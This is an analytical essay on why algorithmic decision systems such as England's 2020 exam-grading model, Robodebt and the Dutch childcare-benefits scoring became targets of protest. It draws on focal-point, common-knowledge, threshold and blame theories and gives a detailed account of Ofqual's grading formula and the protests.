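# When "the algorithm" became the grievance: exam grades, Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and gig work

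## The four episodes and the question they raise

In August 2020, students protesting in London about their school-leaving grades chanted "fuck the algorithm". Covid-19 had forced the cancellation of exams, and Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had used a statistical model to set the grades that university places depend on. Protests against ministers and employers are common, but these students directed their anger at a calculation. A month later, Bush, Lyons and Miller (2020), writing from Melbourne in *Data isn't neutral and neither are decision algorithms*, remarked on how much researchers and journalists enjoyed repeating the chant.

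Commentators often group the exam protest with three other episodes, from Australia, the Netherlands and the gig economy. The four episodes raise the question of whether automated control tends to give the people subject to it a common target, or whether these cases were exceptions.

**England's exam grades (2020).** Ofqual's model adjusted the grades teachers had proposed so that each school's results would resemble those of earlier years. *#FuckTheAlgorithm* (Benjamin, 2022) reports that almost 40% of grades were lowered. Strong students at schools with weak records had little chance of getting the grades their teachers had proposed. The government dropped the model on 17 August, four days after results day, and used the teachers' grades instead, according to *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (Leigh Day, 2020), a statement from the law firm of a student who had challenged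 the model.

Under **Robodebt**, which ran from the mid-2010s to 2020, the Australian government divided welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and demanded money back when the result did not match what they had reported. It pursued several hundred thousand people for debts that many of them did not owe. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and later paid the money back.

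In the **Dutch childcare benefits scandal**, which became public from about 2018, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare support. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose whose claims to check, and foreign nationality raised the risk score. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

**Gig work (from about 2016).** Couriers and drivers for companies such as Deliveroo and Uber have repeatedly gone on strike against apps that assign jobs, set pay and can lock workers out. This episode has no single ending. Workers have won some concessions and court cases, but the companies still use software to manage the work.

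### What would count as a protest against an algorithm

"Algorithm" here means any fixed or learned procedure that turns data about people into decisions about them. The definition is deliberately broad because some of these procedures were simple. Robodebt's core was little more than long division, and Benjamin notes that people were wrong to call Ofqual's fairly simple calculation AI. The definition excludes the officials or managers who chose the procedure. If it included a minister, every protest against the minister would by definition be a protest against the algorithm, leaving nothing to investigate.

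A focal point is anything so conspicuous that people who cannot confer still expect one another to converge on it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, which need not be the best place to meet but is conspicuous enough that each person expects the other to think of it. Would-be protesters have a similar problem, since few of them want to turn up alone, and a named culprit can serve as their focal point.

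A focal grievance is a complaint that many people share, know they share, and direct at the same named target. Knowing that others share it matters a great deal. Without that knowledge, ten thousand people may each suspect a mistake in their own file and never learn that one formula caused all the mistakes.

How does a harm get that far? Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, broke the process into steps. Someone has to notice an injury, then hold another person or body at fault for it, then ask the culprit for a remedy. They called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. On their account a grievance needs a culprit, which separates it from grumbling about the weather or inflation. Their scheme can be adapted into three markers for whether the algorithm itself was the grievance:

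- Protesters named it. (For Felstiner and colleagues "naming" means recognising that one has suffered harm; here it means picking out the algorithm in words.)
- They blamed it for the harm.
- They demanded its removal or change.

A placard from the exam protests, "The algorithm stole my future", meets the markers of naming and blaming, but the protesters' demands are harder to interpret. The Jersey Evening Post's *Hundreds of A-level students protest over results downgrades* (2020) reports that about 300 students demonstrated in Parliament Square on 16 August. Many of them said that the algorithm had penalised students from poorer backgrounds, yet they called for the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign and for universities to honour their offers, neither of which would have changed the model. *Down with the Algorithm!*, Burgin's statement for the small party Left Unity, likewise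 attacks the algorithm in its headline and calls for Williamson's resignation in its closing lines. (Burgin counted at least 1,000 students that Sunday, so the size of the crowd is uncertain.) Leigh Day, acting for an 18-year-old student, had already sent the government a formal legal letter challenging the grading system itself. That letter meets all the markers, while the street protest meets only some of them.

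### Three answers

The most hopeful answer is that automated control creates targets for protest. In *'Fuck the Algorithm'*, written on the day the government gave way, the economist Meadway (2020) saw the protests as the "opening rounds of a new form of protest". Meadway argues that most people expect a government to judge them on their own merits and by a process they can inspect. Statistical models do badly on both counts, so a government that relies on them turns a technical choice into a political one.

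Two days later, the political geographer Amoore argued in *Why 'Ditch the algorithm' is the future of political protest* (2020) that the affair had made algorithms "an object of direct resistance". Earlier campaigns had mostly concerned privacy, meaning how people's data might one day be used, whereas the students objected to how Ofqual had already used theirs.

The chant's later use gives this answer some support. Benjamin describes a protest at Stanford Hospital in California in December 2020, after an algorithm for allocating Covid-19 vaccines had put senior doctors and administrators, many of them working from home, ahead of younger staff on the wards. The protesting staff also chanted "fuck the algorithm". People in another country, with a quite different complaint, had adopted an existing target, which is roughly what one would expect if "the algorithm" was a focal point.

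Still, both writers were more careful than their headlines, and neither claimed that automation reliably leads to protest. Meadway expected most algorithmic processing to cause none, and thought exams were unusual because they combined four things: the model was applied to everyone at once, it was applied in public, it gave each person an individual result, and that result was presented as a measure of the person's merit, with real consequences. Amoore called the meeting of politics and predictive models "unusual", and pointed out that models had for some time been used to score visa applicants, welfare claimants and families thought to be at risk of child abuse.

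Meadway's conditions are useful because the other episodes fit them poorly. Robodebt demands reached people one at a time, at home, and a courier sees only the offers on their own phone. If focal grievances formed anyway, either publicity matters less than Meadway supposed, or someone else, perhaps a journalist or a union, provided it later.

The opposing answer is that common targets are exceptional because automation usually isolates people. It draws on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied three American systems for managing welfare claims, homelessness and child protection in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). In an EdSurge interview, *Why One Professor Says We Are Automating Inequality* (2018), she described such systems together as a "digital poorhouse", an "invisible institution". The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, reviewing the book for Jotwell, reports its argument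 that these systems are harder to organise against because they are hard to see and understand. The Inside Higher Ed review lists "isolating" among the digital poorhouse's features.

One of Eubanks's examples is Indiana, which began automating its welfare applications in 2006. By her account, officials turned down about a million applications in three years, most for the same catch-all reason, failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility. An applicant who gets that reply will probably look for a mistake in their own paperwork. They have no particular reason to ask whether their neighbours were refused too, or to blame IBM, which helped to build the system.

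Eubanks was writing about poor Americans, two years before the exam protests, so calling the four episodes exceptions extends her argument beyond what she claimed. Even in Indiana, the isolation was not complete. Tushnet mentions a backlash there, after which the state brought back some of its human caseworkers.

A third answer holds that "the algorithm" was only a label for a human policy. Thomas (2020), in a post in *Algorithms and Equality* for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, supplied the basis for this view. Thomas wrote that Ofqual's system had no mysterious powers, and that people decided to use it, set its purpose, and picked the data and the weights. Thomas did not conclude that "the algorithm" was just shorthand for what those people did, and part of the post weighs against that conclusion by tracing some of the public anger to the absence of any human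 being who would answer for the results. Other commentators did draw that conclusion. Benjamin describes critics, including social scientists, who thought the chant misplaced because the real trouble lay in wider social and political forces.

Some of the protesters' slogans targeted politicians. At a march on 14 August, Tes recorded signs mocking Williamson and a chant telling the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to go back to Eton, his old private school. On 22 August, five days after the government had scrapped the model, Duncan (2020), in *Gavin Williamson*, found protesters still chanting "Get Gav Gone". This suggests that the formula was not their only grievance, but it does not prove it, because some of the damage outlasted the model. One student told reporters that Durham University had turned her down by four o'clock on results day.

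Benjamin replies to the critics that the students knew all this and were using the algorithm, and the word itself, to attack decision-makers. Eubanks has described her own work similarly, telling EdSurge that she writes about technology to force people to think about poverty. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) takes her book as its example and observes that many people who would never read a book about poverty policy will happily read an attack on the algorithms that administer it.

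This makes the label answer less of a rival to Meadway and Amoore than it first appears. It concerns what people were angry about, while Meadway and Amoore were also interested in how that anger took shape. Even a mere label is a focal point if it brings a crowd together. The main question is whether the same crowd would have formed as fast if civil servants had marked down the same students by hand. Someone who thinks it would have should give the algorithm very little credit. The placards cannot show whether it would have, because everyone who carried one had lived through the automated version.

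### Control with no visible ruler

The choice between these answers bears on the fear that software will come to steer people's choices and chances while nobody visibly rules. Under a visible tyrant, people who have never met can agree on who is to blame and act together. If the same power is spread over millions of separate calculations, the argument goes, each person sees only a rejected application or a low score, blames bad luck or themselves, and does not protest.

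If automated control creates its own targets, this fear is overdone, because people can direct their anger at "the algorithm" when there is no tyrant. If Eubanks's account holds generally, the fear is about right and the four episodes were lucky exceptions. But if "the algorithm" was only a label and protesters were always angry at the ruler behind it, we can learn almost nothing from these cases about a world without a ruler, since each episode had one (a minister, a tax authority, a company). Which answer is right matters more with AI much more capable than anything in these episodes, which might explain every refusal persuasively or head off a complaint before it spread. Even in 2020, Meadway thought that as algorithmic processing became ubiquitous, people might be largely unaware of it and might not much care.

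### Why four famous cases cannot settle it

These episodes are famous because people objected. Using them to draw conclusions about automated systems in general is selecting on the outcome, because it leaves out harmful systems that drew no protest. If eight systems did comparable harm over the same years, four shared grievances would mean that automation produced a common target half the time. If four thousand did, the rate would be one in a thousand. The four episodes alone cannot be used to work out which rate is closer to the truth.

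Because the selection includes only systems that drew protest, it also offers no comparison for identifying causes. All four systems processed people in bulk, but systems that nobody protested against may have done so too, so the cases cannot show that bulk processing leads to protest. They can show that a focal grievance against an algorithm is possible, and what steps led to one.

There is reason to think the silent cases are numerous. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, and that most drop out early because people do not notice the harm, blame nobody, or complain only to friends. The slogan's history also suggests this. Benjamin found #FuckTheAlgorithm on Twitter as early as 2011, but until 2020 nearly everyone who used it was complaining about what social media feeds promoted or buried. These users blamed a named target for nine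 years before students took the phrase into the street.

Counting the systems that caused harm but met no protest would only partly solve this problem. Felstiner and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with shipyard workers who had asbestosis, a lung disease. To find out which of the sick men did not know they were sick, a researcher would have to ask about their symptoms, and those questions might make them notice.

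## Theories of when people find a common target

Naming, blaming and claiming are the steps by which one injured person comes to make a complaint. A protest needs many people to make the same complaint at about the same time, and each has to expect the others to turn up. Social scientists worked on that problem long before there were protests against algorithms, mostly by thinking about riots, strikes and food prices. Their theories give reasons to expect protests against some automated systems but not others, which the four famous cases alone cannot do.

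### Picking the same target

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) treats protest as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do. Chwe distinguishes this from free riding, in which each person would rather stay at home whatever the others do, and so needs a reward or penalty to take part. People with a coordination problem need only confidence that others will join them. Scholars disagree about which description fits protest better. The answer affects how much a common target matters, because a common target helps people coordinate but does little to stop them free riding.

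The experiments in *The Strategy of Conflict* suggest what makes a target easy to agree on. Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they and a partner had parachuted into different parts of an unfamiliar area, each with the same map and no way to talk. On one map, seven out of eight chose to meet at the bridge. On another, with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. The samples were small and informal, but it seems right that uniqueness matters as well as conspicuousness. A single national formula is like the lone house. Separate companies' scoring systems are more like the crossroads. Three of them may turn one person down for a loan, a flat and a job, but the next person has probably dealt with a different three.

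Extra information can also spoil a focal point. Schelling told people that one of a pair earned $100 and the other $150, and that they had to split a $25 tax bill without talking. Twelve of the sixteen who answered split it in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally instead. An official who answers complaints about a formula by listing everything else that affected the result may similarly make it harder for people to unite against the formula, deliberately or not.

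A crowd also has to agree on when to act. A leader can decide, but the authorities can arrest a leader. Schelling thought an "incident" often takes the leader's place, because everyone sees it and expects everyone else to treat it as the moment to act. The signal does not have to be fair or accurate. People with few signals to choose from use what they have, so a crowd could rally against "the algorithm" even if it had misjudged the cause of its trouble.

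### Knowing that others know

Schelling's subjects knew that they had a partner who was also trying to coordinate, but a person who opens a letter at home demanding money does not know of any such partner. The recipients of these letters lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Chwe explains the idea with two co-workers on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement calls out to invite them both for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. If one hears the call but cannot tell whether the other heard it, staying on the bus is safer. Seeing the other look up is not quite enough, because the other may not know who else heard. If their eyes meet, all these doubts disappear at once and both get off.

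Governments can exploit the gap between what everyone knows and what everyone knows that everyone knows. Egypt held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when President Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. After that the government let the loaves shrink gradually and quietly mixed cheaper corn flour into the wheat. Each buyer could notice a smaller loaf, Chwe argues, without having any idea how many others had noticed. (A slowly shrinking loaf also hurts less at each step than a sudden price rise, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

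The way a message is delivered affects whether people know that others have received it. During the 1996 Republican presidential primary in the United States, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they mirrored the campaign's television advertisements. Chwe points out that people watching television know that others are watching, whereas people who took the calls could not tell whether anyone else had been called. Likewise, when an agency writes to people one at a time, they cannot tell whether anyone else has received a letter, even if every letter has the same wording.

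People can badly misjudge each other's views when they have no public evidence of them. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Similarly, most of the people harmed by an automated system might be furious, while each thinks the others have accepted the result.

In a review of *Rational Ritual*, Rouchier objects that people can simply ask one another, and that activists often start in small groups and try to change other people's minds. This is a good objection where people already talk, as classmates do, but it is weaker where the harm is embarrassing. Someone accused of owing money to the state may not want to raise it with the neighbours, and would not know which ones to ask.

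### A worked example

In Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined. That number is the person's threshold, the point at which joining starts to look worth the risk. Someone who is very angry and has little to lose has a low threshold, and someone with a job to protect probably has a high one.

Let r(t) be the share of people protesting at time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

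Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and an automated system harms all of them on the same day, in full view of each other. The person with threshold 0 protests. One protester is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

Now suppose the system does the same harm to the same people, but reaches ten of them each month, at random, until it has reached everybody after ten months. Each person's anger lasts a month. In nine of the ten months, the person with threshold 0 is not angry, so nobody starts. In the remaining month, that person protests, and the other nine angry people are a random selection from the remaining 99. The person with threshold 1 has a 9 in 99 chance of being among them, so the first protester acts alone ten times out of eleven. The chance of reaching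 three protesters is below 1%. On average, about 1.1 people protest over the whole ten months, compared with a hundred when the harm came on one day.

The people and the total harm are the same in these cases. The same failure occurs if the system harms everyone on the same day but nobody can see anybody else, because the person with threshold 1 sees no protesters and stays at home.

When people are angry matters more than when they were harmed. If anger lasts two months, the chance that the two people with the lowest thresholds are ever angry at the same time rises to about 27%. If it lasts ten months, everyone is angry at the same time by the end, and everyone joins. A newspaper or union that keeps attention on old cases could therefore make up for harm that arrives slowly.

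The result also depends on treating thresholds as head counts. Granovetter defined a threshold as a percentage of the group, which equals a head count in a group of a hundred but not in a group of ten. If people respond to percentages, one protester among ten angry people is 10%, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one more person joins. Head counts seem more appropriate where people mainly fear punishment, because the risk to each protester falls as the crowd grows. Under either definition, no more than ten angry people are available at a time.

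Changing a single person can also stop a cascade. If a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the one person with a threshold of 1 in the original hundred, the first protester acts, nobody joins, and the protest ends with one person. Granovetter used this example to show that inferring people's attitudes from what a crowd does is risky. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

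Chance alone can produce such gaps. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and in which crowds of a hundred form at random. In a typical crowd, with one person at each threshold, everyone would end up protesting. But about 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody willing to go second. Over half the crowds therefore end with one protester or none.

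The spread of thresholds can matter more than the average. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final crowd stays at about six people or fewer until the standard deviation, a measure of spread, reaches roughly 12. Just past that, the crowd jumps to nearly a hundred. A system that ruins some people and barely touches the rest could provoke a bigger protest than one that moderately harms everyone, because it creates more people willing to join early.

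Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. For example, if the person with threshold 2 sometimes joins a single protester on impulse, the protest can grow even though nobody has a threshold of 1. The size of a protest is still a poor measure of how angry people were. Some of the silence around other automated systems may have come from chance gaps in people's thresholds, and the exam protesters may have been lucky to have people with the right thresholds nearby.

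### Whom to blame

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Theories of blame help explain where those thresholds come from, since people who are sure who wronged them will probably need fewer others to act before they do.

In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) found three elements in the beliefs that support collective action: a sense of injustice, a sense that acting together can change things, and a sense of "we", usually in opposition to some "they". An injustice frame blames a harm on someone who could have acted otherwise. Gamson held that it requires "motivated human actors" who bear some of the responsibility for the suffering. Without an adversary, the target is likely to remain an abstraction such as hunger or disease. People who blame abstract forces should therefore feel less outrage than people who blame a person for the same harm. In a review of later research, Polletta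 and Chen (2011) likewise report that successful movements offer a clear "we" and an obvious "they".

Some evidence for this comes from *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars 2016), which compared the reasons that more than 5,000 demonstrators gave for taking part with the reasons organisers had put forward, at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Demonstrators' reasons matched the organisers' more closely when organisers blamed a specific person or organisation rather than intangible forces. They also matched more closely when organisers appealed to everyday experience rather than abstract or technical arguments, which suggests that it may be hard to mobilise people against a weighting scheme. But the study covered only people who had already turned up, so it cannot show whether vague blame kept others at home.

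Russia in the 1990s is more useful for that. In *Protest and the Politics of Blame*, Javeline (2003) asked why so few Russians protested when their employers stopped paying them. Javeline reports that at the peak of the crisis, employers owed some $10 billion and about 70% of the workforce had been affected. Many people therefore had a strong grievance at roughly the same time.

On Javeline's account, most of them lacked a definite culprit. Workers could reasonably blame the federal government, local governments, managers, foreign institutions or themselves. The government was not paying enterprises for goods, so some enterprises could not pay their workers. Enterprises were not paying their taxes, so the government could not pay its own workers. Someone who wanted to protest had to work out where to go and whether the people there could do anything about the unpaid wages.

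The main evidence is a 1998 nationwide survey of 2,026 Russian adults, which Javeline analysed in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003). Those who blamed specific culprits, or named specific people who could solve the problem, protested more than those who did not. Organisers' efforts made more difference among people whose blame was vague, as one would expect if organisers helped them find a culprit.

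Javeline considered several rival explanations. Some observers thought Russians were too poor to risk their jobs, and others thought the shadow economy made them comfortable enough not to need their wages. She found the evidence for both weak. She gave more credit to the view that workers lacked organisers, because the official trade unions depended on the government's goodwill and could not lead a revolt. She also accepted that even people who knew whom to blame had reason to leave protesting to others.

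Two gaps in this evidence matter for grievances about algorithms. A survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether blame or protest came first. Some protesters may have learned whom to blame from the speeches at the protest, and Gamson notes that people sometimes act first and develop the politics afterwards. Javeline also argued that complicated grievances mobilise fewer people than simple ones, but she did not test this, because her survey compared only people who shared one complicated grievance.

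An automated decision can be as complicated as unpaid wages. The data may come from one agency and the software from a contractor, while a civil servant chose the settings and a minister approved the budget. However, Javeline thought that how people see a problem matters more than how complicated it is. If people come to see a complicated problem as having one cause, they can act on it, and "the algorithm" is a good candidate for that cause.

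Gamson's and Javeline's views have somewhat different implications for formulas. A formula has no motives, so on Gamson's view it should not produce much outrage until someone connects it to a person who chose it. On Javeline's view a definite target may be enough, particularly if an identifiable office could switch the formula off. Experiments on the outrage deficit bear directly on this disagreement, since they find that the same wrong angers people less when an algorithm commits it than when a person does.

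### The assembly line and the poorhouse

Two writers who studied control, one in factories and one in welfare, reached nearly opposite conclusions about how machinery affects the people subject to it.

In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the economist Richard Edwards studied how American employers had controlled their workers. In older workshops a foreman set the pace and punished the slow, so a worker's quarrel was usually with one foreman. On the assembly line the machinery set the pace, which Edwards called technical control. This eased some of the tension with foremen, but it also tied everyone in the plant to the same speed under the same employer, so a dispute about the speed involved them all. A small group that stopped the line also stopped the whole factory. Edwards saw the sit-down strikes of the 1930s, in which car workers occupied their plants, partly as a result of technical control.

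If Edwards was right, automation can create a common enemy by accident. But after Ford started its moving assembly line in 1913, workers shared the pace of the line for more than twenty years without a strike like the sit-down at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, which began at the end of 1936. By then they also had a new industrial union and a federal law protecting their right to organise, so the assembly line only partly explains the strike.

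Edwards did not think all impersonal control had this effect either. Large companies later turned to what he called bureaucratic control, with written rules, finely divided job grades and promotion ladders. Each worker had a slightly different position to protect, and orders seemed to come from company policy instead of a boss. A system that gives every worker an individual score looks more like bureaucratic control than an assembly line.

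Virginia Eubanks made the opposite case about welfare in *Automating Inequality*. American county poorhouses were miserable, but people of different races and origins lived and ate together in them and could see how much they had in common. Digital systems, she argued, sort poor people into smaller and smaller groups and treat each group differently, so people who suffer from the same policy lose sight of one another. In terms of the threshold model, someone willing to act second may never meet the person willing to act first.

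Her comparison is suggestive, but it is not a measurement. Many people in poorhouses were old, ill or very young, and eating together did not give them much power over the county. The comparison may also exaggerate the isolation of people today, who have telephones and the internet.

Edwards and Eubanks disagree less than they seem to. The poorhouse had almost no automation and the assembly line was among the most mechanised workplaces of its time, yet both put large numbers of people under the same treatment in the same place. Software can group people in a similar way by treating everyone alike at a known moment, or it can separate them by giving each person a separate result at a separate time.

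### Predictions

These theories suggest four conditions under which an automated system should become a focal grievance. Each of them could turn out to be wrong.

- **Simultaneity.** A system that harms many people at once, as England's exam model did on results day, should meet joint protest sooner than one that spreads similar harm over months or years. Fast mass protest against a system that works through its cases one by one, with nobody collecting them, would count against this.
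- **Visibility.** Protest should grow when people discover how many others the system has harmed, for instance after a news report or in an online group. If protest simply rises and falls with the amount of harm, then Chwe's common knowledge is doing little work.
- **A name.** A short name that picks out one system should help people converge on it. People facing many unnamed systems should find it harder to agree on a target, even if the total harm is greater.
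- **An owner to blame.** Outrage should be stronger where people can connect the system to a minister, an agency or a company that could have acted otherwise. Sustained protest against a system with no apparent owner would be a serious problem for Gamson.

The name is the hardest of these to test, because protesters and journalists often invent one themselves. A catchy name at the end of a scandal is weak evidence that the name helped the protest grow, unless people were already using it beforehand.

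Organisers complicate all four predictions. A union can gather cases that arrived months apart, tell members about each other, coin the name and identify the responsible manager. Where the conditions are missing, the theories still allow for protest, but they imply that it should come later, after someone has put in a lot of work.

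## England's exam grades in August 2020

Of the four episodes, England's exam grades come closest to meeting all the conditions for a focal grievance. On 13 August 2020, exam boards issued 718,276 A-level grades under a single model from a single regulator. (English students usually take A levels at 18.) If the theories are right, protest should have come quickly, and it did. It is harder to establish what the students were protesting against, which depends partly on how the model worked.

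### How Ofqual calculated a grade

For each subject, Ofqual asked teachers what grade each student would most likely have got in the exam, and where the student ranked in the class. It trusted the ranks more than the grades. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's account of the process, cites research suggesting that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades, and that their predictions tend to be too high. The grades teachers sent in fitted this pattern, and the share of A*s, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% if Ofqual had accepted them. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Ministers had directed Ofqual to keep overall results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible.

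For each subject in each school, Ofqual therefore worked out what share of the class should get a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who had reached that grade in the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for whether the current class was stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual used students' results in their GCSEs, the exams they sit at 16, to predict the share who would reach the grade, based on how students with similar results had done nationally. It made this prediction for the current class (q) and for the school's earlier classes (p). The weight r is the proportion of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, in the current class or the earlier ones, whichever was lower, so that a few records could not greatly change the prediction.

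Ofqual illustrated the method with a class of 35. Over three years, 6.7% of the school's students in the subject had got an A*. The current class had slightly better GCSE results than its predecessors, so q (6.5%) was higher than p (5.2%). With r at 0.89, P came to about 7.9%, or three students. The teachers' three highest-ranked students got A*s, the next five got As, and so on down to the student in 35th place, who got a U (ungraded) even if the teachers had expected a pass. In a class of this size, the teachers' proposed grades affected the calculation only through the rank order.

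Exam boards then turned the ranks into notional marks so that they could move students near a grade boundary up or down if a subject's national totals needed adjusting.

Small classes have too little history to predict from, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades for them. It measured class size as an average of current and past entries. If that average was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the statistical prediction, giving the two equal weight at 10. Above 15, it used only the prediction.

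Because teachers tended to be generous, students in small classes stood to gain. Ofqual foresaw this and considered lowering other students' grades to keep the national totals fixed. It decided against this because students in large classes would then have got worse grades than their school's prediction justified. The choice was defensible, but its effects were very uneven. The share of A*s came out 19 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin, where about 72% of schools had very small classes, but 0.2 points above it in psychology, where about 8% did.

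Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they gained too. *F**k the algorithm* (Kolkman, 2020) quotes an analysis that found their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than double the rise at state comprehensives.

### A strong student in a school without top grades

Suppose a school enters 30 students for a subject every year, and none of its last 90 got an A*. This year's class resembles the earlier ones except for one student, whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally. Her teachers propose an A* and rank her first.

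Since c is zero, the school can get an A* only through the adjustment for GCSE results. In Ofqual's illustrative national table, 36.1% of students in the top decile got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth decile from the top. If she replaces a student from the fifth decile, the expected number of A*s in the class rises by about 0.36. That is 1.2% of a class of 30, so P is 1.2% if Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results. The boards can award only whole grades, and 0.36 rounds to zero, so she gets an A at best.

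With a second student like her in the class, the expected number would rise by 0.71, which rounds up to one. The one her teachers had ranked higher would then get the A*. She would also have got an A* in a class of four, because her teachers' grade would have stood.

A top grade at such a school was unlikely but not impossible, since a stronger class could earn one and the boards' final adjustment could lift a student who was just short. Kolkman goes further, describing it as extremely unlikely, if not impossible. In the example, the student's own GCSE results did little for her because they raised the prediction for the whole class, and by too little to matter.

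When Ofqual tested its model on 2019 data, more than 90% of students came within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual could call this reasonably accurate by its own standard, but a student whose university offer required an A could lose the place if the model's grade was one too low.

### Counting grades and counting students

Compared with the teachers' assessments, the final results were one grade lower in 35.6% of cases, two lower in 3.3% and three or more lower in 0.2%. They were the same in 58.7% of cases and higher in 2.2%.

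Writers often present these as percentages of students. Kolkman does so with the total of almost 40%, and *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) does so with the separate figures. Ofqual's report counts grades. Its total of 718,276 is the number of A-level entries, and most students had more than one. Ofqual itself blurs the distinction when it concludes that most students received the grade their school had submitted.

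The difference affects how many people had reason to be angry. Students usually take three A levels. If grades had been lowered at random, about 77% of students with three A levels would have had at least one lowered. The real share was probably smaller, because much depended on the school and the size of the class, but it was still probably well above the 40% that people tend to quote.

About 25,000 grades, a small percentage of the total, fell by two steps or more. In Granovetter's model, protests start with people who will act when few or no others have, and students who lost that much were good candidates for this role.

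### From Scotland's reversal to England's

English students had just seen a similar dispute in Scotland. On 4 August, a month after the International Baccalaureate issued formula-based grades, Scotland's exams authority released results that it had calculated in much the same way as Ofqual. Many students objected that the authority had marked them down unfairly. Within a week the Scottish education secretary, John Swinney, restored every lowered grade (Bhopal and Myers, 2022, *The impact of COVID-19 on A Level exams in England*).

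Before English students opened their results, they could already know that a government had just backed down over grades like theirs. This gave them a demand to make and a reason to expect that others would make it too. The speed of the English protest is therefore weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because few people who object to an automated system have seen a similar objection succeed the week before.

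A House of Commons committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that outsiders could examine it. Ofqual had held back the full details to stop schools from gaming the model, and it released the technical account only on results day.

People were already complaining about the algorithm by name on Wednesday 12 August, the day before the results and before the protests began. Heaton and colleagues quote a tweet from that day warning that "that algorithm is going to screw you". They collected no tweets from before that date, so they cannot show how widely people had used the name earlier.

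The results came out on Thursday 13 August, and students marched in London on Friday. On Saturday, one of the most widely shared tweets said that another Ofqual algorithm alone would decide the GCSE results due the following week. The demonstration in Parliament Square took place on Sunday, and the government withdrew the calculated grades on Monday 17 August. Kolkman places the famous chant outside the Department for Education, where hundreds of students had gathered.

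Students could do little to solve the problem themselves. According to Kolkman, appealing was complicated and students had to pay for it. Universities faced financial penalties if they grew by more than 5%, so they could not simply admit everyone who had narrowly missed an offer. A general reversal was the best hope for most students, though many might have spent that weekend appealing their own grades if Ofqual had offered a quick and free way to do so.

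The government also had reasons to give way that had little to do with the size of the protests. Ofqual's tests had used nearly four million GCSE grades from 2019, more than five times the number of A-level grades, and far fewer of the GCSE grades came from classes small enough for the teachers' grades to count. If the government had waited until the GCSE results, it would have faced a much larger group of angry families. It is therefore hard to say how much the protesters contributed to the reversal, compared with the legal challenges, the press, the Scottish precedent and the approaching GCSE results.

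Benjamin notes that students ended up with the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The government also lifted its cap on university places.

Arguments about blame continued. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, appeared to blame Ofqual and said he had not known how large the problem was. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told students that a "mutant algorithm" had affected their results. The phrase suggests that the procedure had changed into something nobody intended, but Ofqual's report had described the pattern of results across subjects as a sign of the approach "operating as intended". The model's results followed from decisions about what to protect, and ministers had made the main one by asking for results in line with earlier years.

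Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, Jonathan Slater, resigned over the affair. Williamson kept his job that summer, though the protesters had demanded his resignation.

### Who acts in 18,239 tweets

Heaton and colleagues studied whom people on Twitter blamed. They collected 18,239 English-language tweets posted in the United Kingdom between 12 August and 3 September 2020, and removed duplicates. They used software to find words that were unusually common compared with a 36-billion-word sample of internet text, and from these identified four possible culprits: the algorithm, Ofqual, the government and students. They then read examples of each word in context to see who was described as doing what to whom. For example, "The algorithm downgraded students" presents the algorithm as acting, while "the algorithm used for A-level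 grades" doesn't mention who used it.

Writers mostly described the algorithm as the one acting. Widely shared tweets said it "caused today's chaos", denied people university places and gave students "Us and fails". Sometimes writers called it Ofqual's algorithm or the government's, which divided the blame between the procedure and its owner.

Users portrayed Ofqual as having ignored warnings and offers of expert help. Some singled out its chair, Roger Taylor, especially in early September, when he answered questions from a parliamentary committee. The government appeared most often in posts about its U-turn or as the party that "must" do something, such as accept the teachers' grades. Students nearly always appeared as people affected by the actions of others.

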